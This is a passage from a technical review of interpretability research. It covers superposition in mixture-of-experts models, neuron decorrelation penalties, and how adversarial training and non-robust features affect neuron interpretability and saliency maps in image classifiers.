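Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with a version of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. The input had 100 equally important features. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the other networks divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 1, 2 or 5 active at a time. Their measure of features per dimension was

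$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $k$ the number active at a time, $m$ the dimensions in each expert and $p_e$ how often the router uses expert $e$. The dense network had the most superposition. The ratio fell towards 1 as the number of experts increased.

The trend across experts is less certain than the gap between the dense network and the one with four experts, because the paper also describes $p_e$ as the average weight the router gives an expert's output. These weights add up to 1, while usage rates add up to $k$. If Chaudhari and colleagues used the weights, dividing by $k$ made the ratio too low for the networks with 10 and 20 experts. The network with four experts uses only one at a time, so both definitions give the same ratio.

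Superposition fell partly because the networks with experts represented fewer features. With 20 dimensions, a ratio of 1 means a network represents about 20 of the 100 features, and the dense network represented more. The dense network also had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The abstract still suggests that experts may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance.

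The experiment doesn't show that neurons became monosemantic. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it doesn't overlap with others, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Each expert's hidden layer is linear, so nothing pushes the features in an expert with several dimensions to line up with individual neurons. Even non-overlapping features were fairly rare in another of their experiments, in which each network had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. When the router started with random weights, 461 out of 1,000 experts had no such feature and 387 had only one. Each network had enough dimensions across its experts to give every feature its own, but only one expert was active at a time. That expert may need to represent several features from the same input, which would explain why the experts still used superposition.

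Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied the neurons of 12 full language models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and pieces of computer code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron works almost as well as 64, the concept isn't spread widely across the layer. Probes on single neurons often came close to the best possible score in experts but did much worse in dense models.

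Models that used a smaller share of their experts tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent. The total number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time, scored higher than a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

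A successful probe shows that a neuron detects a concept, but the neuron may also respond to other things, as one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars. The method may also have favoured models with experts, because Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer and the best expert for each concept, which gave models with more experts more chances to do well.

Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. Half the sample was positive before this filtering, but the router may have sent an expert mostly tokens with the concept. That would make it easier for a probe to get a high F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. If 90 per cent of the tokens had the concept, a probe that always answered "yes" would score 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. They inferred from the scores that superposition was lower but didn't measure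 it, and they thought some probably remained.

### Penalising correlated neurons

Another approach is to add a penalty to the loss when the activations of different neurons are correlated. *Training for Interpretability*, an informal, undated essay, reports trying this on a language model of about 30 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Its polysemanticity score is higher when a neuron's activity is spread more evenly over different kinds of context. The penalty reduced the correlation between neurons by about 40 per cent but, to the author's surprise, raised the polysemanticity score by about 15 per cent.

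The essay compares the penalty with three other constraints. The unconstrained model had a perplexity of 19.8 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The figures are approximate and, for each constraint, come from the strength that the essay highlights.

| Constraint | Change in polysemanticity score | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on correlation | +15% | 1.5 |
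| Penalty on polysemanticity itself | −20% | 0.5 |
| L1 penalty on activations | −5% | 3 |
| Only the strongest 10 per cent of neurons active | −30% | 0.7 |

The author trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A manual check of 20 neurons per version found four clearly monosemantic neurons with the correlation penalty and five without any constraint, which is no real difference. It found nine in the version that allowed only the strongest 10 per cent of neurons to be active, but about 35 per cent of that model's neurons never activated on the test data.

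Although the experiment is small, there is a good mathematical reason to expect that decorrelated neurons need not be monosemantic. Consider a linear layer $h=Wx$ whose features are independent and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. The covariance of neurons $k$ and $l$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_k,h_l)=\sigma^2\sum_i W_{ki}W_{li},$$

which is zero when the two rows of $W$ are at right angles. Superposition depends on the columns of $W$ instead, and polysemanticity on how many nonzero entries each row has, so a penalty on correlation doesn't directly target either.

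Layer (a) in the first table of this report represents three features in two dimensions. Its rows are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and their dot product is 0 − 0.435 + 0.435 = 0, so the two neurons are uncorrelated. Both are still polysemantic, and the layer is in superposition. The neurons in layer (b), which has no superposition, are also uncorrelated and polysemantic. The penalty would be zero for both layers, so it would not push either one to change.

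The penalty can even make a monosemantic neuron polysemantic if features tend to occur together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and each has its own neuron. The neurons are then correlated too, so the network is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by changing the second neuron's activation from $x_2$ to $x_2-0.5x_1$. The covariance with the first neuron is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but the second neuron responds to both features. This could explain why the polysemanticity score rose, though the essay didn't test it. The essay's explanation is that the model still had to fit the same features into the same number of neurons and mixed them in a different way.

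### Whether monosemantic neurons cost performance

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help performance. Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed inhibiting them, while Yan and colleagues (2024) argued for encouraging them.

A constraint can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to monosemanticity, so the drawbacks of the methods above don't settle whether monosemanticity itself hurts performance. The correlation penalty raised perplexity even though the neurons became no more monosemantic. Letting only 10 per cent of neurons be active reduces how much a layer can represent at once, which could raise the loss regardless of how many concepts each neuron represents. Sparse weights are computationally inefficient partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices.

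A fairer test compares networks of the same size that do the same task with different kinds of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues came close to this with toy networks. The more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss at some sizes when there were no spare neurons, and a lower loss when there were. If language models behave the same way, inhibiting monosemantic neurons could help a model with too few neurons, and encouraging them could help a model with spare neurons. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so it is unclear which case applies.

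## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust, but many researchers think it also affects the neurons. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, lists it among the methods that make a network more interpretable during training. Much of the support for this view comes from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an answer, or from a layer's activations taken as a whole. Both could become easier to interpret without any change in the number of concepts each neuron responds to.

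### Neurons that respond to the wrong picture

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, tested whether neurons that seem to detect objects still do so when the image is adversarial. They altered 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, to fool AlexNet and two deeper classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They attacked all three together so that the alterations would not be specific to one network. They made ten altered copies of each photograph, each aimed at one of the ten labels that the networks rated least likely. For each neuron, they then compared the 1 per cent of photographs that activated it most with the 1 per cent of altered images that activated it most.

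One VGG-16 neuron responded to birds' heads in photographs. In adversarially altered images, it responded to many kinds of object, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to real birds. The attack could have changed the network's answer in the final layers without changing this neuron's responses. Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons detect patches of an image that help to tell the classes apart, rather than objects.

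To check this across all the convolutional layers, they scored how specialised each neuron was. If $p_j$ is the share of a neuron's top photographs that belong to class $j$, the score is

$$\sum_{j,k}p_j\,p_k\,e^{-d_{jk}^2/2},$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. A neuron whose top photographs all come from one class scores 1. The more specialised a neuron was, the less the true contents of its top altered images resembled its top photographs, and the more their false labels did.

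Five volunteers, who didn't know how the score worked, each looked at 2,000 pairs of neurons and picked the one that more consistently represented a high-level concept. They agreed with the score 84 to 89 per cent of the time. But the score doesn't measure monosemanticity. In one pair, a neuron for birds scored 0.17 and a neuron for yellow objects scored 0.05, although each had a single clear theme. A polysemantic neuron can also score higher than a monosemantic one. A neuron whose top photographs are split equally between two classes four steps apart scores 0.50, while one whose top photographs are split equally among ten breeds of dog, each two steps from the others, scores 0.22.

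The experiment also can't establish whether the bird neuron represents one concept or several. The altered images may contain a faint pattern that the neuron already used to detect birds, or the attack may have activated the neuron through interference from other features.

Biological neurons may also be easy to disrupt. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports that small changes to an image could completely alter which category a neuron responded to most strongly in the inferior temporal cortex, which primates use to recognise objects. Single units in adversarially trained networks were harder to disrupt than these biological neurons. Either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or a visual system can recognise objects reliably even if its individual neurons are easy to disrupt.

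### Training neurons to ignore the attack

Dong and colleagues then retrained the three networks with a loss that penalised such changes in the neurons:

$$\alpha\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x^*),y\big)+\beta\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $x^*$ is an adversarial version of it, $y$ is the correct label, and $\phi$ is the activations of the last convolutional layer. The first two terms train the network to label both versions correctly, with equal weight ($\alpha=0.5$). The third term, the consistency loss, penalises any difference between the two sets of activations, with $\beta=0.1$. Training on correct labels alone might leave the neurons disturbed, because the later layers could learn to compensate.

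After retraining, the neurons' top altered images showed much the same things as their top photographs, even for the most specialised neurons. The layer also became more stable. In the original ResNet-18, an altered image was on average 1.34 times as far from photographs of its true class as those photographs were from each other. In the retrained network, the ratio was 0.98. Accuracy on photographs fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

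This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training directly rewarded the property that the test measured, and the altered images had been made to fool the original networks. The retrained networks classified 41 to 46 per cent of those images correctly. When Dong and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, with a simple one-step method that changed each colour value by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy was only 4 to 10 per cent. Attacks designed for the retrained networks might have disturbed their neurons too.

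Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper with the same title, used fresh attacks and also reported results on unaltered photographs. They trained the networks with a similar loss and measured the last convolutional layer with the same kind of specialisation score. On photographs, the average score hardly changed, going from 0.0162 to 0.0161 in AlexNet, 0.0296 to 0.0287 in VGG-16 and 0.0261 to 0.0251 in ResNet-18. On adversarial images, it rose in all three networks, most clearly in ResNet-18, from 0.0133 to 0.0206.

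They also used Network Dissection, which compares the part of an image where a neuron is active with regions that people have outlined and labelled. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the two overlap enough. The table gives the percentage of neurons that matched a concept. The last two columns are totals for six types of concept: colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects.

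| Network | Training | Textures, in photographs | Objects, in photographs | Any concept, in photographs | Any concept, in adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 13.3 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 28.6 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 20.7 | 16.4 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 11.9 | 34.6 | 62.4 | 13.0 |
| VGG-16 | Adversarial | 18.0 | 30.9 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 12.7 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 12.2 |
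| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 21.3 | 33.8 | 69.8 | 26.7 |

Adversarial training made the matches between neurons and concepts hold up much better under attack, especially in VGG-16. On photographs, the number of neurons that matched a concept rose slightly, but considerably in ResNet-18, mainly because more neurons detected textures. The number of object detectors stayed the same or fell. Both papers compare ordinary networks only with networks trained on the whole loss, so they don't show how much of the change came from the consistency term.

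### Pictures made from a robust network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used standard adversarial training, with no consistency term. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and on a simpler version that groups some of the classes into nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. The attacker could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, with colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this changes each colour value by about 0.008, or two steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

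| Task | Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine categories | Ordinary | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Nine categories | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |

They first tried to recover an image from its representation, $R(x)$, which is the network's activations in the last layer before the output. Starting from an unrelated image $x_1$, they looked for the change $\delta$ that brought its representation as close as possible to that of a target image $x_2$:

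$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert.$$

In the ordinary network, the altered image's representation ended up nearly identical to the target's, but the image often still looked like the starting image. In the robust network, the altered image came to look like the target, even when the starting image was random noise or the target came from a class the network had never been trained on. Engstrom and colleagues also limited how much the starting image could change. A small change was enough to get close to the target's representation in the ordinary network, while the robust network needed a change much larger than those allowed during its adversarial training.

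This is good evidence that image similarity in robust networks matches human judgments more closely than in standard networks. It gives no information about single neurons, because rotating the layer's axes would leave every distance between representations unchanged.

Engstrom and colleagues next applied feature visualisation to individual neurons, each a single entry in the representation. They did not use regularisation, the extra constraints that researchers usually add to stop the images from turning into noise. For the ordinary network, the results mostly looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. For the robust network, each neuron produced a recognisable pattern, which was the same whatever the starting image. For two randomly chosen neurons, they also showed the test photographs that activated them most, and these contained the patterns in the synthesised images.

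Finally, they adjusted other photographs to raise a chosen neuron's activation, stopping as soon as it exceeded that of every other neuron in the layer. This blended a new pattern into each photograph and left most of the original picture intact. Raising one neuron's activation added stripes, and raising another's added red limbs. This is causal evidence that stripes activate the first neuron, but it doesn't show that nothing else does. If a neuron responds to both stripes and wheels, the procedure will add whichever raises its activation fastest.

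Trying many starting images makes a neuron's second trigger less likely to stay hidden. It can still be missed, because every starting image can lead to the same hybrid, like the dog and bathtub in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Synthesising images for random directions in the same layer would also help to check whether single neurons look any clearer than those directions.

All of this evidence about single neurons consists of pictures that Engstrom and colleagues, and their readers, judged by eye. Some show randomly chosen neurons and photographs, so the team can't have picked only the best cases, but others show neurons the team selected. The difference between the two kinds of network is easy to see, but nobody scored it, and the pictures don't show how many concepts a typical neuron responds to.

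### Whether only the pictures became clearer

Robust networks might simply be easier to visualise. A synthesised image depends on the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the neuron's activation fastest. If adversarial training removes noise from the gradient, the image will look better even if the neuron responds to photographs as before.

Adversarial training could make a neuron's synthesised image clearer without making the neuron more selective. Suppose a neuron's activation is the dot product of the image with a pattern $u+v$, where $u$ looks like stripes and $v$ looks like random specks. The two patterns are at right angles, and $v$ is three times as long as $u$. If photographs contain almost nothing that resembles $v$, the photographs that activate the neuron most all have stripes. But when we adjust an image to activate the neuron, we add a multiple of $u+v$.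 The result looks like noise because $v$ makes up 9/10 of the squared length of that change. If training removes $v$, the synthesised image shows clean stripes, but the neuron still ranks photographs in the same order.

Removing $v$ also does not separate the concepts within $u$. If $u$ blends a cat and a car, the neuron still responds to both after training, although the blend becomes easier to see.

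In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) provide direct evidence that robust networks suppress fine noise. The average difference between neighbouring filter weights was about 40 per cent lower after adversarial training in AlexNet and in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), but slightly higher in ResNet-50. When they added random noise to photographs, it passed through the first layer of the ordinary AlexNet but hardly affected the first layer of the robust one. The gradient reaches the pixels through the same first-layer filters, so smoother filters should also give smoother synthesised images.

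The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about the human-like features of robust vision networks rested mostly on visualisations, and calls for extensive experiments with people. It also notes that networks made robust by methods other than adversarial training show the same apparent gain in interpretability, so the gain may come from robustness itself.

### What people can predict from photographs

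Researchers can test the objection that adversarial training only cleans up the gradient by showing synthesised images to some people and photographs to others, then comparing their judgements. If the objection is right, adversarial training should help only the people who see synthesised images.

Zimmermann and colleagues included an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 among the nine networks in their forced-choice study. They chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. When the reference images were synthesised, people predicted the robust network's units significantly better than the ordinary network's. They also did better on the robust network than on any other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, which researchers had used for most of their work on visualisation methods.

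With photographs, however, most of the differences between the nine networks were not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none of the design choices they compared, including robust training, made units easier to interpret. This result fits the objection and is the best evidence that much of the improvement is in the visualisations.

The study could have missed a small improvement. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest that mattered in practice. The main test also used photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. They repeated it with less extreme photographs for the ordinary ResNet-50 and a network trained on captioned images, but not for the robust network. If adversarial training mainly removes a neuron's weaker, unrelated responses, the main test would have missed that effect.

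Forced-choice scores like these also can't show whether the robust units represented fewer concepts. More selective units may not be easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how many images a unit was active on and how easy it was to interpret.

Within a network, neurons that are easier to interpret seem to be more robust, at least to random noise. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that neurons' interpretability scores correlated with how stable their responses were under white noise. It also found that neurons that tend to be active at the same time as the rest of the population were less interpretable. These results don't show that making a network robust to attacks would make its neurons more interpretable, because both are correlations and adversarial changes have very different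 effects from random noise.

### From objects to colours and textures

Tests on labelled photographs show that adversarial training changes the neurons, but not in the way the synthesised images suggest. Chen and colleagues applied Network Dissection to ordinary and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The robust networks were trained on attacks with a budget of 3, the same as Engstrom and colleagues used. Adversarial training consistently produced more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors. In GoogLeNet, colour detectors doubled and texture detectors increased by 34 per cent, while object detectors fell by 20 per cent and part detectors by 26 per cent.

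The remaining object detectors tended to respond to simpler things. Compared with the ordinary AlexNet, the robust one had 30 fewer neurons for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which labels neurons with a different automatic method, reports a similar pattern. At the end of training, its ordinary network had two neurons for colours and its robust network had 30. In the second-to-last layer, the robust network had one neuron for dogs (the ordinary network had 15), three for cars (the ordinary network had 11) and three for cats (the ordinary network had 10).

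Both studies record which existing images activate the neurons instead of synthesising new images, so cleaner gradients can't explain these results. Adversarial training must have changed what the neurons respond to. The patterns that Engstrom and colleagues named, stripes and red limbs, are also closer to textures and colours than to whole objects, but a neuron for red is not necessarily more monosemantic than one for dogs.

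The same shift can occur without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on images whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings. It had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the ordinary network. After further training on normal photographs, it had fewer texture detectors and more object and part detectors. Perhaps any training that makes the usual details unreliable shifts neurons towards detecting simpler patterns.

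The same paper provides the closest measurement to a count of concepts per neuron. Chen and colleagues counted how many of Network Dissection's roughly 1,400 concepts each neuron detected at least weakly. The average was 26.07 in the ordinary AlexNet and 22.43 in the robust one, a fall of 14 per cent. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. This suggests that adversarial training makes neurons somewhat more selective on photographs, so the objection is probably only part of the explanation.

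However, the threshold for counting a concept was very low: the region where the neuron was active and the region people had labelled had to overlap by only 1 per cent of their combined area. Related concepts also count separately. A neuron for dogs' faces might overlap with the labels for dog, head, ear and muzzle, which would count as four concepts. If adversarial training turned it into a neuron for stripes, the count could fall even though the neuron had lost no unrelated meanings. If the count did measure polysemanticity, an average of 22 would mean that robust neurons are still far from monosemantic.

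Chen and colleagues also found that Network Dissection's main label for a neuron could be misleading. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the robust networks identified either object correctly, they went by shape about two-thirds of the time, compared with a quarter for the ordinary networks. It seems odd that networks with more texture detectors would rely more on shape. To find out why, Chen and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and counted how many correct answers changed.

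In the ordinary AlexNet, switching off a texture neuron changed nearly twice as many texture-based classifications as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of each, so the texture neurons also helped the network to recognise shapes. A neuron with a single clear label can also have several roles. One neuron in the ordinary AlexNet, labelled "spiralled", responded to round patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Switching it off affected clocks and cars that the network had recognised by shape, but also reddish-pink cars, birds, chairs and bicycles that it had recognised by texture.

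### Comparing networks that differ in accuracy

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, and accuracy may itself affect interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues later replaced the people in their forced-choice test with a model of how similar two images look. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.80 for single units, close to the estimated limit of 0.82 given the noise in human answers. Across 835 vision networks and more than 70 million units, the more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. Units also became less interpretable within a network as training made it more accurate.

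A robust ResNet-50 is about 18 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary one. If its units were easier to interpret, that might be because it had learned less. But it is unclear whether learning less makes units more or less interpretable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable. It also found that dropout made neurons' concepts clearer but increased redundancy, so clearer neurons don't necessarily mean that the network uses the layer more efficiently.

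A fairer test would use the same photographs to compare robust and ordinary networks of equal accuracy, including photographs that activate each neuron only moderately. It would score the clarity of a neuron's concepts separately from their number, as SemanticLens does. It would also need a separate measure of superposition.

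## Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

The main alternative to the superposition account is that adversarial training makes neurons easier to interpret by removing non-robust features. For example, if a faint texture across the whole picture helps tell dogs from cats, an ordinary classifier will probably learn it, and a neuron that detects the texture will look meaningless to a person. This explanation can be right only if ordinary photographs contain such patterns and networks rely on them.

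### Why an accurate classifier uses weak patterns

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used artificial data in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show how a classifier can come to depend on patterns that are easy to reverse. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The first number in the input, $x_1$, equals the label 95 per cent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other $d$ numbers is random noise with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

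Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of any one weak number matches the label only 51 per cent of the time, but averaging the weak numbers cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the average and largely ignore $x_1$.

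An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.06 hardly affects $x_1$. But subtracting $0.06y$ from every weak number moves their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses $x_1$ instead and is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do very well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. With these numbers, a classifier that is wrong on a fraction $e$ of ordinary inputs can be right on at most a fraction $19e$ of attacked ones, so a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack.

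Something similar happened in a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, but adversarial training did not. A classifier that used only the better-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into general definitions. For them, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This is broader than a direction in activation space, because it includes functions that no network represents. With two classes, a feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label:

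$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0.$$

It is also robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. These are the values for the artificial data above:

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
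|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak number | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak numbers, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

A network whose only hidden neuron computes the average has no interference between features, but an attacker can still fool it. After adversarial training, the neuron computes $x_1$ instead. Both before and after, the neuron detects one feature and the layer holds one feature per dimension. But a person could point to $x_1$ in the input and not to the average, so before adversarial training the neuron was monosemantic but uninterpretable.

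That description depends on counting the average of the weak numbers as one feature. This makes more sense than counting each number separately, because the network can't recover the individual numbers from the neuron's activation and the differences between them aren't useful to it. If they were counted separately, the first neuron would be extremely polysemantic.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose. Suppose a robust detector of floppy ears is given an extra term that is zero on every real photograph but large on attacked ones. The new detector agrees with the original on all ordinary data, yet it counts as a useful non-robust feature. Every dataset has non-robust features in this sense, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook.

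### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues made a small adversarial change to each photograph in a training set so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to a different class they had chosen. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog so that the classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels. If the changes had only exploited a flaw in the first classifier, the new network would have learned nothing from them about real cats.

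In one version, they chose the wrong label at random for each photograph, and in the other, they gave every photograph of a given class the same wrong label. The second version is the harder test because the visible content predicts the wrong answer. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns from the shapes of dogs will label unaltered photographs of dogs "cat" too. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10 and the simplified ImageNet with nine broad categories.

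| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, one wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. The new networks learned these patterns even when the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

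In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered the photographs instead. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated one and adjusted it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted image should keep the patterns that the robust network uses, while everything else in it should be unrelated to the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate on the original test photographs, both unaltered and under attack. When they filtered with an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the training data can therefore make a network more robust without adversarially training that network.

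Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these photographs. Transfer alone is weaker evidence, because two networks trained on the same task might simply make the same mistakes.

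### Leaked cues and genuine flaws

A weakness of the version with random labels is that a small change can shift a visible pattern slightly towards the new label, even though it can't reverse the pattern. The visible content is otherwise unrelated to a random label, so the new network can learn from even a faint shift.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten patterns from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier limited to these patterns and trained on the set with random labels was 23.5 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust patterns might have leaked more. On the set with one wrong label per class, the same method reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues designed that set so that a classifier relying on the visible cues would give wrong answers. The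 43.7 per cent in the last row of the table is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 per cent above it.

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. An ordinary attack on a classifier $f$ lowers the loss for the wrong label $t$. Nakkiran's attack also tries to keep ten other classifiers, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, at the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell\big(f_i(x+\delta),y\big).$$

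Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and both nearly always fooled the classifier they were aimed at. Ordinary adversarial examples also fooled a freshly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for Nakkiran's. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with one wrong label per class, a network trained on the ordinary attack's images classified 23.7 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 2.5 per cent for a network trained on the new attack's images. The latter network had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and gave the expected wrong label to 75.9 per cent of the unaltered photographs.

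Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features under any sensible definition. Each image was all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds of image even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable because it later memorised the wrong labels.

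Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some adversarial examples come from flaws in a network. But they argued that fixing those flaws would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also pointed out that the examples that failed to transfer had taught a new network nothing, as they would expect if shared patterns cause transfer.

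Both kinds of weakness are real, but the evidence suggests that predictive patterns are the more common kind in ordinary classifiers. Standard attacks find such patterns without being designed to, while Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to avoid them. Only the relabelling experiment gives strong support for this view, and the other experiments fit either view.

People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, describes an experiment in which people had to choose the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did much better than chance on most of the images. A neuron that detects a non-robust feature might therefore score above 0.5 in a forced-choice test, even if nobody could say what it detects.

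### Why robust networks have clearer saliency maps

The best-known link between robustness and interpretability concerns saliency maps. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The plots followed edges and other visible parts of the object in robust networks, but looked like noise in ordinary ones. They also attacked both kinds of network with much larger changes to the images than they had used in training. The robust networks' adversarial examples looked like members of another class, while the ordinary networks' looked like noisy versions of the original picture. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory".

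Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. If $g$ is the saliency map for an image $x$, meaning the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the pixels, they measured the match between the two by

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $x\cdot g$, this match is also the size of the smallest change that flips the answer, so the clarity of the saliency map and the robustness of the classifier are the same quantity. The discussion of synthesised images used the pattern $u+v$, where $u$ looks like stripes and $v$ looks like specks and is three times as long. If the photograph is $u$, with length 1, a classifier that uses $u+v$ has a match and a robustness of $1/\sqrt{10}$,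 about 0.32. Removing $v$ from the pattern raises both to 1.

This example has no hidden neurons, so the link between robustness and clear saliency maps can't depend on how many concepts a neuron represents.

The relation also held on average in real networks, though less exactly. Etmann and colleagues trained increasingly robust networks by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, without adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the typical match rose with robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. They warned against treating the match as interpretability. If a saliency map marks a black area because a missing stroke there matters, that part of the map adds nothing to $x\cdot g$, though it may be informative to a person.

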